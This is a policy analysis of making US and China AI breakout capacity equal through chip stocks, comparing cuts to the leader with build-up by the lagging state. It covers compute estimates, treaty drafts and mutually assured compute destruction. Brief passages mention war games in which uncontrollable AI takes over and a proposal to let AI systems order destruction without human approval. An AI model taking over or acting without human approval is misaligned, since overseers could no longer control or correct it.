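# Equal AI breakout capacity: cutting the leader's chips or letting the lagging state build up

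## What breakout capacity is and how it can be made equal

Breakout capacity is a state's ability to reach a forbidden AI capability after it starts to violate an agreement. The idea comes from nuclear arms control, where breakout time is the time a state would need to make enough fissile material for one bomb. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep that time at a year or more. An AI agreement would set a different limit, for instance on the computation a developer may use to train one model, but a party might similarly sign, keep everything it needs to exceed the limit, and later exceed it faster than the others can react.

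The worry is unequal when one party holds far more AI chips than the other. Today the United States is the leading state, the party with the larger chip stock, and China is the lagging state. An agreement could bring the two to parity by leveling down, which means cutting the leading state's stock to the lagging state's level, or by leveling up, which means letting the lagging state build or buy chips up to a ceiling, the largest stock the agreement allows a party. Either way, each party first has to state what it holds in a baseline declaration, and inspectors check later cuts or growth against it. Chips that a party holds but has not declared are its hidden stock, which adds to its breakout capacity without being counted.

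### Why chips are the thing to count

Developers train an AI model by running a very large number of arithmetic operations over data on specialized processors. The computation used in a leading training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. OpenAI's GPT-4 took roughly 25,000 processors in 2023. By 2030 a single frontier model could take millions, according to expert estimates quoted in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. A state without enough chips cannot do such a run, however good its researchers are.

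McGuire goes further and argues that China already equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, so that the American lead rests on computing power alone. The case for counting chips does not depend on this strong claim, because chips are a necessary input and outsiders can count them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and shipments leave a trail in customs records. Better algorithms, which leave no such trail, and the factories that make new chips are also sources of breakout capacity, but the stock of finished chips is the usual place to start.

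A state's chip stock is all the AI chips it holds or can direct. Most of the American stock is chips the government can direct but doesn't hold, because companies own them. According to figures in *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. To break out, Washington would have to commandeer private data centers or work with a willing company.

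AI chips differ too much in power to compare by count alone, so the common unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a data-center chip from 2022. *AI Chip Owners*, a public database from Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed.

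One known weakness of the H100e unit is that it ignores memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal once a model is trained and has to serve users. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market under American export rules, counts for only about 0.15 H100e, yet ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* judges it arguably better than the H100 at running finished models. The gap between computing power and the capacity to run models is also growing. According to a November 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. H100e is a fair yardstick for an agreement that forbids a large training run. But if an agreement forbade a huge workforce of AI agents, two chip stocks that look equal in H100e could differ greatly in how many agents they can run.

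### The formula and the clock

Breakout time runs from the start of a violation to the forbidden capability. If that capability comes from a training run of known size, the time follows from a division:

**breakout time = computation needed ÷ (chips diverted × useful speed per chip)**

The computation needed is measured in operations. The chips diverted are those the violator uses for the forbidden run, which may be fewer than it owns. Useful speed is the speed a chip achieves in practice, which is always below its advertised peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

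The response window is the time the other side has to discover and answer a violation before it becomes decisive. It equals the breakout time if reaching the capability is itself decisive, and is longer if the violator needs further weeks to put its new model to use. Detection time, which runs from the start of the violation to its discovery by the other parties, uses up the first part of the window, leaving the rest for consultation, sanctions or force. If the window equals the breakout time, a detection time of 20 days leaves nine days to act when breakout takes 29 days, and 125 when it takes 145.

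### A worked example

This example uses invented figures chosen for easy arithmetic. The leading state holds 10 million H100e and the lagging state holds 2 million. Each chip does 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about a fifth of the H100's 8-bit peak, and the forbidden training run needs 10²⁸ operations. No other state holds any chips.

If the leading state diverts everything, its chips together do 4×10²¹ operations a second. Dividing 10²⁸ by that gives 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The lagging state's chips do 8×10²⁰ operations a second, and its run takes 12.5 million seconds, about 145 days. The two routes to parity, and one point between them, then look like this:

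| Arrangement | Leading state's stock | Lagging state's stock | World stock | Leading state's breakout time | Lagging state's breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 10 million | 2 million | 12 million | 29 days | 145 days |
| Leveling down | 2 million | 2 million | 4 million | 145 days | 145 days |
| Common ceiling of 5 million | 5 million | 5 million | 10 million | 58 days | 58 days |
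| Leveling up | 10 million | 10 million | 20 million | 29 days | 29 days |

All three agreements make the parties equal, but the breakout time differs by up to a factor of five between agreements. Under parity, breakout time multiplied by the world stock is constant, about 580 million chip-days in this example, so a longer breakout time always means fewer chips in the world. The common ceiling combines the two routes. The leading state gives up half its stock and the lagging state builds up to two and a half times its current stock, and the world total still falls from 12 million chips to 10 million. Any ceiling below 6 million chips per party lowers the world total.

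Leveling up also leaves the leading state's breakout time unchanged, while the lagging state's drops from 145 days to 29. Leveling down lengthens the leading state's time and leaves the lagging state's as it was.

The example assumes that a violator uses every chip, but it could use only some of them. In the starting position, the leading state could divert one chip in five and still finish in 145 days, as fast as the lagging state could with all its chips, while the other four-fifths continued ordinary work. A violator could also have more chips than it declares. If the lagging state declares 2 million H100e and conceals another half a million, its real breakout time is 116 days, while the other side is planning for 145.

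Parity can also fail if one side's chips are slower in practice than their ratings suggest. Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best Chinese AI chip of 2025, is rated at about 0.77 H100e in the figures ChinaTalk uses. McGuire reports that researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found it performs only 60% as well as an H100. On those numbers, a stock of 910Cs rated at 2 million H100e would do the work of about 1.6 million, and breakout would take about 185 days. A party with such chips would have good reason to object that equal ceilings in H100e leave it with less breakout capacity.

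### How large the American lead is

The real gap is probably wider than five to one. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated, largely from customs records, that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The lead was still growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, put the American share of new computing power in the first half of 2026 at 78%.

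Converting a country's share of computing capacity into an amount requires a world total. Stanford HAI puts that total at 17.1 million H100 equivalents (H100e), and ChinaTalk quotes an Epoch AI figure of 20 million. According to 何, Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the United States held about 75% of frontier capacity at the end of 2025. Using the 20 million total, a 75% share is 15 million H100e, and a state with a tenth would have 2 million, a ratio of more than seven to one.

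A separate count of China's side lands close to that. ChinaTalk tried to add up every chip that Chinese companies had obtained by any means:

| How China gets the chips | Median estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
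| Renting chips abroad over the cloud | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The first three rows, which count chips physically in China, sum to about 1.8 million. A second ChinaTalk analyst, working independently from how much computing power China's AI models would need, also arrived at roughly 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude.

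The American lead is a little over five to one if China's rented chips are counted and about eight to one if they are not. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, explains that these chips sit mostly in Southeast Asia and that renting them is generally legal as long as neither the owner nor its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China. He estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's computing power. Rented chips count under the definition of a chip stock because China can direct them. They are less useful for a breakout than chips at home, since a foreign owner who learns of the violation can switch them off. ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese developers could use them for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. That objection looks weaker, since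 distance would hardly affect a run that stays inside one foreign data center.

Smuggled chips are the closest thing to a hidden stock that exists today, and estimates of their number are imprecise. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates it in two ways. Indictments and press investigations allege that smugglers diverted nearly 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025, and scaling that figure up for undetected cases gives a median of 530,000. The number of gray-market sellers inside China and the size of their deals suggest about 700,000. Combining the two estimates gives a median of 660,000, roughly a third of China's total, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mostly because the share of smuggling that is ever detected is unknown, and Epoch AI places it anywhere between 10% and 80%.

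Newer evidence points to the upper half of the range. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis in December, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a whole data center draws about twice as much as its chips. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers whole data centers, it would power about a million H100s. The figure includes most of another year of smuggling, so it does not contradict Epoch AI's median for 2025.

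Several published figures seem to conflict with these, mostly because they measure something else. CSIS projected 14.3 million AI chips for the United States and 4.6 million for China at the end of 2025, only a threefold lead, but it counted chips without adjusting for their computing power. 何 reports the same effect in Epoch AI's data, where China has about 18% of the world's chips by number and 10% of the computing power. An older Epoch AI dataset, which covers large chip clusters as of May 2025, gives China 15%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives 11%, but it measures electrical power, which overstates the share of whoever owns less efficient chips. Counts by owner also differ from counts by location. The AI Chip Owners database assigns a chip to the company that owns it, wherever the data center is, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* states that its Chinese totals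 leave out smuggled chips.

These figures are all for existing stocks, and yearly production is even more lopsided. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. In that case, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and to get 9 times as much computation out of each gigabyte, which together make a gap of roughly 100 times. McGuire similarly forecasts that Huawei would reach about 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 even if it made 2 million chips, double his central assumption. These percentages leave out Google's chips and Huawei's Chinese competitors, and a change in American chip sales to China could make them out of date.

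Total supply is growing so fast that any stock figure soon goes out of date, including a baseline declaration that took a year to negotiate. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. With steady growth at that rate, three-fifths of all the AI computing power ever sold would be less than a year old. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of the AI chips it builds for Google, about as much computing power as ChinaTalk could find inside China.

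The breakout formula depends on the chips diverted, so it matters how much of a national stock could go into one forbidden run. Epoch AI points out that most AI computing power probably does not go to the leading AI developers. Much of it serves cloud customers or ranks posts and advertisements, so a full diversion would interrupt many businesses. CSIS argues that the right measure is whether a state can gather enough chips for one laboratory to match the leader, not the national total. It judged that China could already match clusters of 100,000 processors, which the largest American training runs used at the time, and could keep up as they grew toward half a million. The largest clusters have since grown, and in November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.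 Even so, CSIS is right that concentration matters, because a lagging state that puts its stock under one command could come closer to a full diversion than a leading state whose chips belong to competing companies.

### Where the talks stood in late 2026

Days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely and saw an opening only for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks. The two governments reached a narrow agreement to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November, and to open a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), citing a White House fact sheet in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify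 using the channel. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.

The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). None of these reported outcomes limits chips by either route.

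## The case for cutting the leading state's chip stock

If the United States and China ever negotiated a limit on chips, the most direct way to reach parity would be for the United States to give some up. In the worked example above, the cut to 2 million H100e makes the leading state's breakout five times slower and gives the lagging state no new chips to break out with. It also leaves the world with a third as much computing power for anyone to misuse, whether a company acting without its government's knowledge or a later government that no longer feels bound by the agreement.

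Few writers argue for cutting the leading state's chip stock as a way to reach parity. People who want fewer chips in the world usually want to delay superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they would apply the same limits to everyone. Much of their reasoning still applies, because it concerns how fast a violator could move.

### If the agreement fails

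The best recent argument for small chip stocks comes from Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique of *AI 2040: Plan A*, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2026. The scenario recommends that the United States and China hold back AI software from about 2030 while they keep building data centers. The critique compares those data centers to flammable structures in a city trying to keep a fire outside its gates.

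Under Plan A, the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and 100-fold again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software, about five times faster. If the agreement broke down in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year before this growth would take about two weeks. In 2040 it would take less than a day.

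The same ratio applies to cuts. Cutting the leading state's stock fivefold would make its explosion about three times slower, which is a useful delay but smaller than the fivefold slowdown for a training run of fixed size. A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on the online forum LessWrong doubted the most extreme speeds, because some experiments take a week to give a result however many chips a developer has. This is a fair objection to the 2040 figure, and it also weakens the case for cutting, since removing chips does little to slow research that is mostly spent waiting for results.

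Forethought's second argument doesn't depend on exact speeds. Governments that start with few chips can add more once they know that inspections work, but those that start with many would have to destroy very expensive data centers and factories if inspections failed, and would be very reluctant to do so. Forethought therefore leans towards banning new chips and factories first and letting software advance slowly, though it is unsure which order is safer overall. The ban would freeze stocks at their present unequal levels, so the leading state would still have to cut its stock to reach parity.

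The AI Futures Project also considered a full shutdown of AI development, which it calls Plan S, but did not recommend it, partly because it expects such an agreement to break down over time, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026). One LessWrong commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same concern, arguing that governments should use a shutdown to reduce the number of chips and factories and to ban research into better chips, because what matters is how many exist when the shutdown ends.

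A cut also appeals to Washington because it doesn't add to China's strength. Forethought worries that Plan A would bring China nearly level in computing power and, because developers would have to publish their algorithms, level in software too. If the agreement then collapsed, China would be much better placed to win the race that followed. But a cut wouldn't preserve the American lead either, because both states would restart from 2 million H100e, so anyone who mainly fears losing that race has reason to dislike parity by either route.

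### The MIRI draft agreement

The nearest thing to a full treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

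The draft has two main thresholds for training:

- Below 10²² operations, a developer may train a model without telling anyone.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing before it starts.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal, apart from exceptions the coalition may grant for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The upper threshold was already low when the authors chose it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which they class as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10²⁴ operations to train. A separate rule limits further training of models that predate the agreement to 10²³ operations.

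Within 120 days, each party would have to bring every group of chips larger than 16 H100e into declared sites that inspectors can visit. A group of 16 would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so smaller groups pose little risk. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Gathering the chips makes them easier to monitor and easier for other parties to disable if the owner breaks the agreement. If inspectors could not tell what a site's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

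Chip production would continue, and inspectors would track each new chip from the factory to a declared site. Any factory they could not track would have to stop making AI chips. The coalition's Executive Council, on which the United States and China each hold a veto, could also cap annual production at a level that replaces aging chips and allows modest growth. The stated purpose of the cap is to stop a party from stockpiling chips for a quick breakout.

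These provisions limit what parties may do with their chips but don't aim to equalize stocks. The articles on chips contain no national totals and don't require any party to give up working chips, so a state that begins with five times as many as its rival could still have five times as many after the 120 days. Destruction appears only as a supervised procedure. Broken and surplus chips still count as working until inspectors certify that the owner has destroyed them, which prevents a party from pretending to scrap chips it has hidden.

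Scher and colleagues considered destroying chips and accept that it would lengthen breakout time. They estimate that a state might need a decade or more to break out if the chips and the industry that makes them were gone. They decided against destroying chips because they think inspectors can verify how chips are used, and because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI.

Their thresholds show why the draft has to rely on inspectors. At the speed assumed in the worked example, 2 million H100e could in principle perform 10²⁴ operations in 21 minutes. A state would have to be limited to about 200 H100e for the same run to take 145 days. A cut to parity therefore does nothing to enforce so low a threshold. It would delay a breakout meaningfully only if the dangerous capability needs a far larger run, such as the 10²⁸ operations in the example. Nobody knows how large that run would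 be.

### Plan A* and the proposal to dismantle the industry

A looser idea, "Plan A*", came from a LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project scenario. Its proposer, apparently a staff member at Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, had worked on the scenario for months. In Plan A, governments slow down algorithms and let data centers multiply. In Plan A*, they heavily restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms advance, expecting the chip shortage to slow that advance substantially. The proposer thinks that in many possible worlds this alone would gain 15 to 30 years.

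The proposer gave no calculation for that figure. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. Fifteen years at that rate would reduce it by a factor of 14 million, and no conceivable cut in chips could make up for that. The claim therefore rests on the strong assumption that researchers need large numbers of chips to discover better algorithms, so that a shortage slows those discoveries too. Another participant estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, but also gave no source. One commenter ranked Plan A* among about five plans that can compete with Plan A, but nobody worked out how it would perform. Plan A* also wouldn't create parity, because a shortage that hits both states equally preserves the leader's advantage.

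Another participant wanted to go much further and have the United States, its allies and China destroy a large part of the existing chips, the factories that make them, and the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. They would also disperse the engineers. If the agreement later collapsed, rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years, long enough to negotiate a new agreement.

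One of the scenario's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about a secret project with 100,000 chips. In a world with hardly any data centers, such a project could improve its algorithms for years while negotiations dragged on and end up alone with superintelligence, whereas it would gain little advantage in a world full of them. The proposer answered that spies would have a more than 70% chance of finding the project, and that AI chips mostly fail after about five years, so it would soon need replacements. The argument about replacements is good if the chip factories are gone, but much weaker for a simple cut to parity, where factories keep producing chips that smugglers can divert.

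### How to remove chips, and how quickly a state could get them back

"Cutting the stock" can mean several things, which differ greatly in how long they would delay a state that decided to break out.

| Method | World stock | What the leading state must do to reverse it | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy chips, keep the factories | Falls | Buy new chips | About eight months |
| Destroy chips, factories and lithography machines | Falls | Rebuild the industry | 10 to 20 years |
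| Export chips | Unchanged | Recover them from the new holder | Weeks with consent, perhaps never without it |
| Seal chips in storage | Unchanged, partly idle | Break the seals and reconnect them | Days to a few months |
| Convert chips to permitted uses | Unchanged | Load different software | Hours or days, longer if the hardware has changed |

The leading state could soon replace the chips it destroyed. The eight-month figure depends on its purchases following the recent trend, in which computing power grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a state with 10 million H100e would expect to add another 8 million in about eight months, as many as the cut removed. A lasting cut therefore also needs a limit on production, like the annual cap in the MIRI draft.

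Destroying the factories too would make the cut last much longer. One participant estimated 10 to 20 years, and China's experience gives that some support. Another commenter, quoting a report in The Economist, said China has been trying to build its own EUV machine since about 2019, finished a prototype in 2025 and hopes to produce working chips with it by 2028. That would be about nine years for one part of the supply chain, even with state backing and help from former ASML engineers.

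Nobody in these discussions estimated how long export, storage or conversion would take, so the last three rows are rough guesses based on the physical work involved.

The effect of exporting chips depends on who receives them. If the leading state in the worked example sent 4 million H100e to the lagging state, each would hold 6 million and need 48 days to break out. This would create parity without wasting chips, but it would strengthen the rival and leave the world total at 12 million. Sending the chips to a third country would give that country a breakout capacity. If the leading state still owned the chips and used them remotely, it would hardly have cut its stock, although the host could switch them off.

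Sealed storage appeals to a leading state because the chips still exist, but this also makes it a weak cut. Suppose the leading state keeps 2 million H100e running, seals away 8 million and then decides to break out openly. If it needs 30 days to bring the sealed chips back, it finishes the forbidden run after about 53 days. With the 8 million destroyed, it would need 145. Forethought reports that under Plan A, countries would keep some chips in "cold storage" in proportion to their shares from before the agreement, 80% for the United States and 8% for China. If the two sides destroyed each other's active data centers, the American advantage would rise from about two to one to ten to one, so China would have good reason to object to calling the arrangement parity.

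Conversion leaves the chips running but restricts them to permitted work, such as serving existing AI models or running the scientific simulations that one LessWrong commenter suggested for chips bought back by governments. A state that openly broke the restrictions could return the chips to training almost at once. Slower cables between the chips would delay this somewhat, because training a model takes much more communication between chips than running a finished one, and the owner would have to replace the cables first. Locks built into the chips might eventually do better, but Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate that locks able to withstand a state trying to break them in secret would take two to five years to develop. Until then, conversion mainly shortens the time needed to detect a secret violation and does little to lengthen breakout time.

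Governments could also stop producing chips and let existing ones wear out. This would shrink every stock, but a five-to-one ratio would stay the same unless the leading state retired its chips faster.

### Better algorithms wear away a fixed ceiling

The main objection to any chip ceiling is that developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips. If the computation needed for the forbidden capability falls threefold a year, so does breakout time. In the worked example, better algorithms would cancel the benefit of a fivefold cut in about 18 months.

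| Years after the agreement | Breakout time with a fixed ceiling of 2 million H100e | Breakout time with a fixed ceiling of 10 million | Ceiling needed to keep breakout time at 145 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 days | 29 days | 2 million |
| 1 | 48 days | 10 days | 670,000 |
| 2 | 16 days | 3 days | 220,000 |
| 3 | 5 days | 1 day | 74,000 |

Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A discovery like that would shorten a 145-day breakout time to 20 days, and the other side might not know it had happened. Some critics of Plan A fear a larger jump, to an algorithm so efficient that it reaches superhuman ability on modest hardware, in which case no ceiling would help.

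That last possibility is hard to rule out, but there is some evidence against it. A reply in the LessWrong comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* points out that there have been few sudden design improvements that work with far less computing power than the leading models use. Scattered consumer hardware is also a poor substitute for AI chips. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful decentralized training run had reached only about 0.1% of a leading model's scale.

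Lowering the ceiling on chip stocks as algorithms improve could counter steady progress, but every reduction would mean removing more chips from owners who are using them. That would be much harder than changing the training thresholds in the MIRI draft. When delay would create a security risk, the head of the coalition's technical body can change those thresholds at once for 30 days. After that, the Executive Council must approve the change, and either the United States or China can block it. Reductions in the chip ceiling also could not continue for long, because at a threefold reduction each year, the ceiling would reach about 34 chips after ten years.

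A lasting ceiling therefore needs limits on research too. The MIRI draft would restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on more efficient chips. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible, partly because they estimate that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. The participant who wanted to destroy the factories doubts that the regulators and publication rules in Plan A could slow algorithmic progress by more than half. At half the present pace, algorithmic progress would offset a fivefold cut in chips in about three years instead of one and a half. Restrictions also carry a political risk, because a council of two governments that decides which research is legal would concentrate power. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that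 many international schemes to restrain AI would do the same.

Better algorithms shorten breakout time by the same factor at any ceiling, so a lower ceiling keeps its advantage. Breakout always takes five times as long under a limit of 2 million H100e as under a limit of 10 million, but by the third year that means five days instead of one.

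## The case for letting the lagging state build up

Leveling up spares the leading state from giving up working chips, which is the hardest part of a cut. In the worked example, leveling down would take 8 million H100e from American owners. Google, the world's largest owner of AI chips, has about 5 million, according to Epoch AI. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data center a year late costs more than $500 million over the center's life, or more than 5% of its total value. Eight million H100s would need about 11 gigawatts. At Carnegie's rate, leaving them idle for a year would cost roughly $56 billion, and scrapping them could cost as much as $1 trillion. Newer chips do more work per watt, which would lower both figures.

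The lagging state would also gain more from leveling up. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that China would refuse an agreement that fixed it in second place. Either route to parity would answer that objection, but only leveling up would give China more chips, which it could put to uses the agreement permits. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Chinese policymakers want AI to strengthen a wide range of industries and services, and that their goal is not artificial general intelligence. If Chan (2026) is right, an agreement could give China much of what it wants from AI while forbidding the dangerous capability.

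Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that more chips could also make permitted AI safer. The safest way to build a model might need ten times as much computation as the most efficient way. Today's models, for example, write out much of their reasoning in words that people can check, and more efficient designs might not. If chip stocks grew fivefold a year, developers could make up for the tenfold difference in about a year and a half. With a fixed stock, the extra computation would slow them down tenfold.

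Kokotajlo also describes roughly two war games in which players limited the computing power for AI development but couldn't see how developers used it. Research on AI safety made little progress for several years, then a new administration lifted the limits, and AI systems that nobody could control took over. Games are weak evidence, but they point to a real danger of leveling down, which is that governments could gain time by cutting chips and then fail to use that time.

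### How other countries catch up under Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is the fullest recent plan for letting others catch up. The group recommends the plan but thinks it is unlikely to happen.

In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and pause AI development for about six months while they set up monitoring. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, writes that the two governments find the existing chips, move them to licensed data centers that both sides can inspect, and take joint control of the supply of new ones. Chip companies may then sell only to licensed customers, and auditors in the factories check where each chip goes.

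Existing companies continue to train and sell models, up to a capability limit that both countries raise together at the same rate. In the mid-2030s the countries pause at about the level of the best human experts. They use systems at that level to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend, and allow superintelligence in 2040.

Chip stocks keep growing throughout. The closest thing to a ceiling comes in the 2030s, when countries use tradable limits on computing power to hold economic growth to one doubling a year. This ceiling would rise every year, unlike the fixed 10 million H100e in the worked example.

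### Catching up in knowledge and in chips

Plan A would close China's gap in knowledge much more fully than its gap in chips. Companies would have to publish their model designs, training methods and safety techniques, along with logs of what their research data centers are doing. Data centers that serve customers would stay private. The AI Futures Project expects dozens of companies around the world to reach the frontier once research is public and sudden leaps in capability are forbidden.

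The plan's split of chips is less equal. Forethought reports it as follows:

| | Before the deal | 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% |
| China | 8% | 20% |
| Other countries | 12% | 45% |

The American lead over China in computing power would shrink from 10:1 to 1.75:1, and other countries would gain more of the world's chips than China would. Kokotajlo confirms that the United States keeps its lead in computing power throughout, so the "enforced tie" that Alexander writes would suit China can only be a tie in what the models are allowed to do.

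This shift would not require anyone to give up chips. World computing power would grow about 10,000-fold over the 2030s, so the American stock would still grow more than 4,000-fold even as its share fell by more than half. China's stock would grow about 25,000-fold. Parity would require a further shift in shares, for example to 27.5% each.

Publishing the leader's algorithms can shorten the lagging state's breakout time without giving it more chips. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a LessWrong critique of the scenario, puts the American lead in model quality at perhaps eight months. If that lead came entirely from algorithms, and the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year, publishing them would roughly halve China's breakout time, from 145 days to about 70 in the worked example. Some of the lead surely comes from having more chips, so the real effect would be smaller.

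Knowledge is also permanent. Kokotajlo prefers more chips to better algorithms partly because governments can destroy a data center, but nobody can uninvent an algorithm. The same reasoning counts against publishing everything. Forethought points out that if the agreement collapsed and both sides destroyed their new data centers, China would still know the best algorithms and probably the best chip technology.

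### Mutually assured compute destruction

The AI Futures Project's answer to the danger of a faster race after a collapse is mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side can destroy the data centers the other has built since the deal. Kokotajlo describes two ways to arrange it and would use both:

- **Codes.** New American chips stop working unless they keep receiving a code from China, and new Chinese chips need a code from the United States.
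- **Location.** The United States builds its new data centers in a country within China's reach, such as Mongolia, and China builds in one within American reach, such as Canada. If the deal fails, each side can seize the other's sites. Kokotajlo expects the staff to destroy the chips before losing them.

He wants both sides to lose their new chips without missile strikes on data centers outside Washington. The older chips in cold storage would survive, so China would come close to the United States in chips only while the agreement lasted. That makes the plan easier for Washington to accept.

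In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that deliberately exposed data centers could invite a first strike, seizure, sabotage or hasty destruction during a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. But data centers are valuable and easy to hit, so in a crisis each side might act early for fear of losing the chance to act at all.

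His objection is weaker against codes than against exposed locations. If China stopped sending its codes, the United States could still stop sending its own, because neither side needs its data centers to retaliate. Either side would gain little by stopping first unless it had secretly learned to run its chips without the codes, a possibility Forethought also raises. With exposed locations, a state could gain by moving first, sending troops to defend its own data centers and seizing its rival's before the rival reacted. Forethought suggests keeping each country's forces well away from its own sites.

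Either side might also see an advantage in destroying everything. The critic in *Is it Actually a Deal?* suggests that China could come out ahead if its economy depended less on AI chips. The United States might be tempted because it has ten times as many chips in storage. The critic adds that no instrument can detect dangerous AI research the way radar detects missiles in the air. Experts would disagree about whether research had become dangerous, and a government could mistake ordinary research for a breakout or use the uncertainty as a pretext.

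Kokotajlo doesn't mention Friedman in the interview, but he answers similar worries. He argues that destroying the other side's data centers should have severe consequences for the attacker, so that governments do it only to prevent something worse and settle smaller disputes with threats, tariffs and bargaining. In the comments on *Is it Actually a Deal?*, one of the scenario's authors argued that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present race and offered to adopt a better one if anybody proposed it. These replies explain why a government wouldn't destroy data centers over a trade dispute, but they don't address Friedman's harder case, in which a government expects to lose its data centers anyway and decides to attack first.

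The heavy losses also create the opposite problem, that nobody would carry out the threat. If the United States broke the agreement, China would have to choose between joining the race and destroying the new data centers on both sides. Forethought thinks China would probably race. To carry out the threat, China would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could quickly rebuild them, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

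Kokotajlo accepts that governments might back down if they thought the danger was modest, but argues that the world would still have gained several years to study AI. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but it would leave nobody to catch a false alarm.

These problems matter because the agreement could easily fail. Friedman reports that the scenario's own analysis puts the chance of it collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. The arrangement would also become more complicated as other countries caught up. Forethought notes that if some European data centers were within reach of China and the rest within reach of the United States, the United States would have to rely on China to help stop a European breakout.

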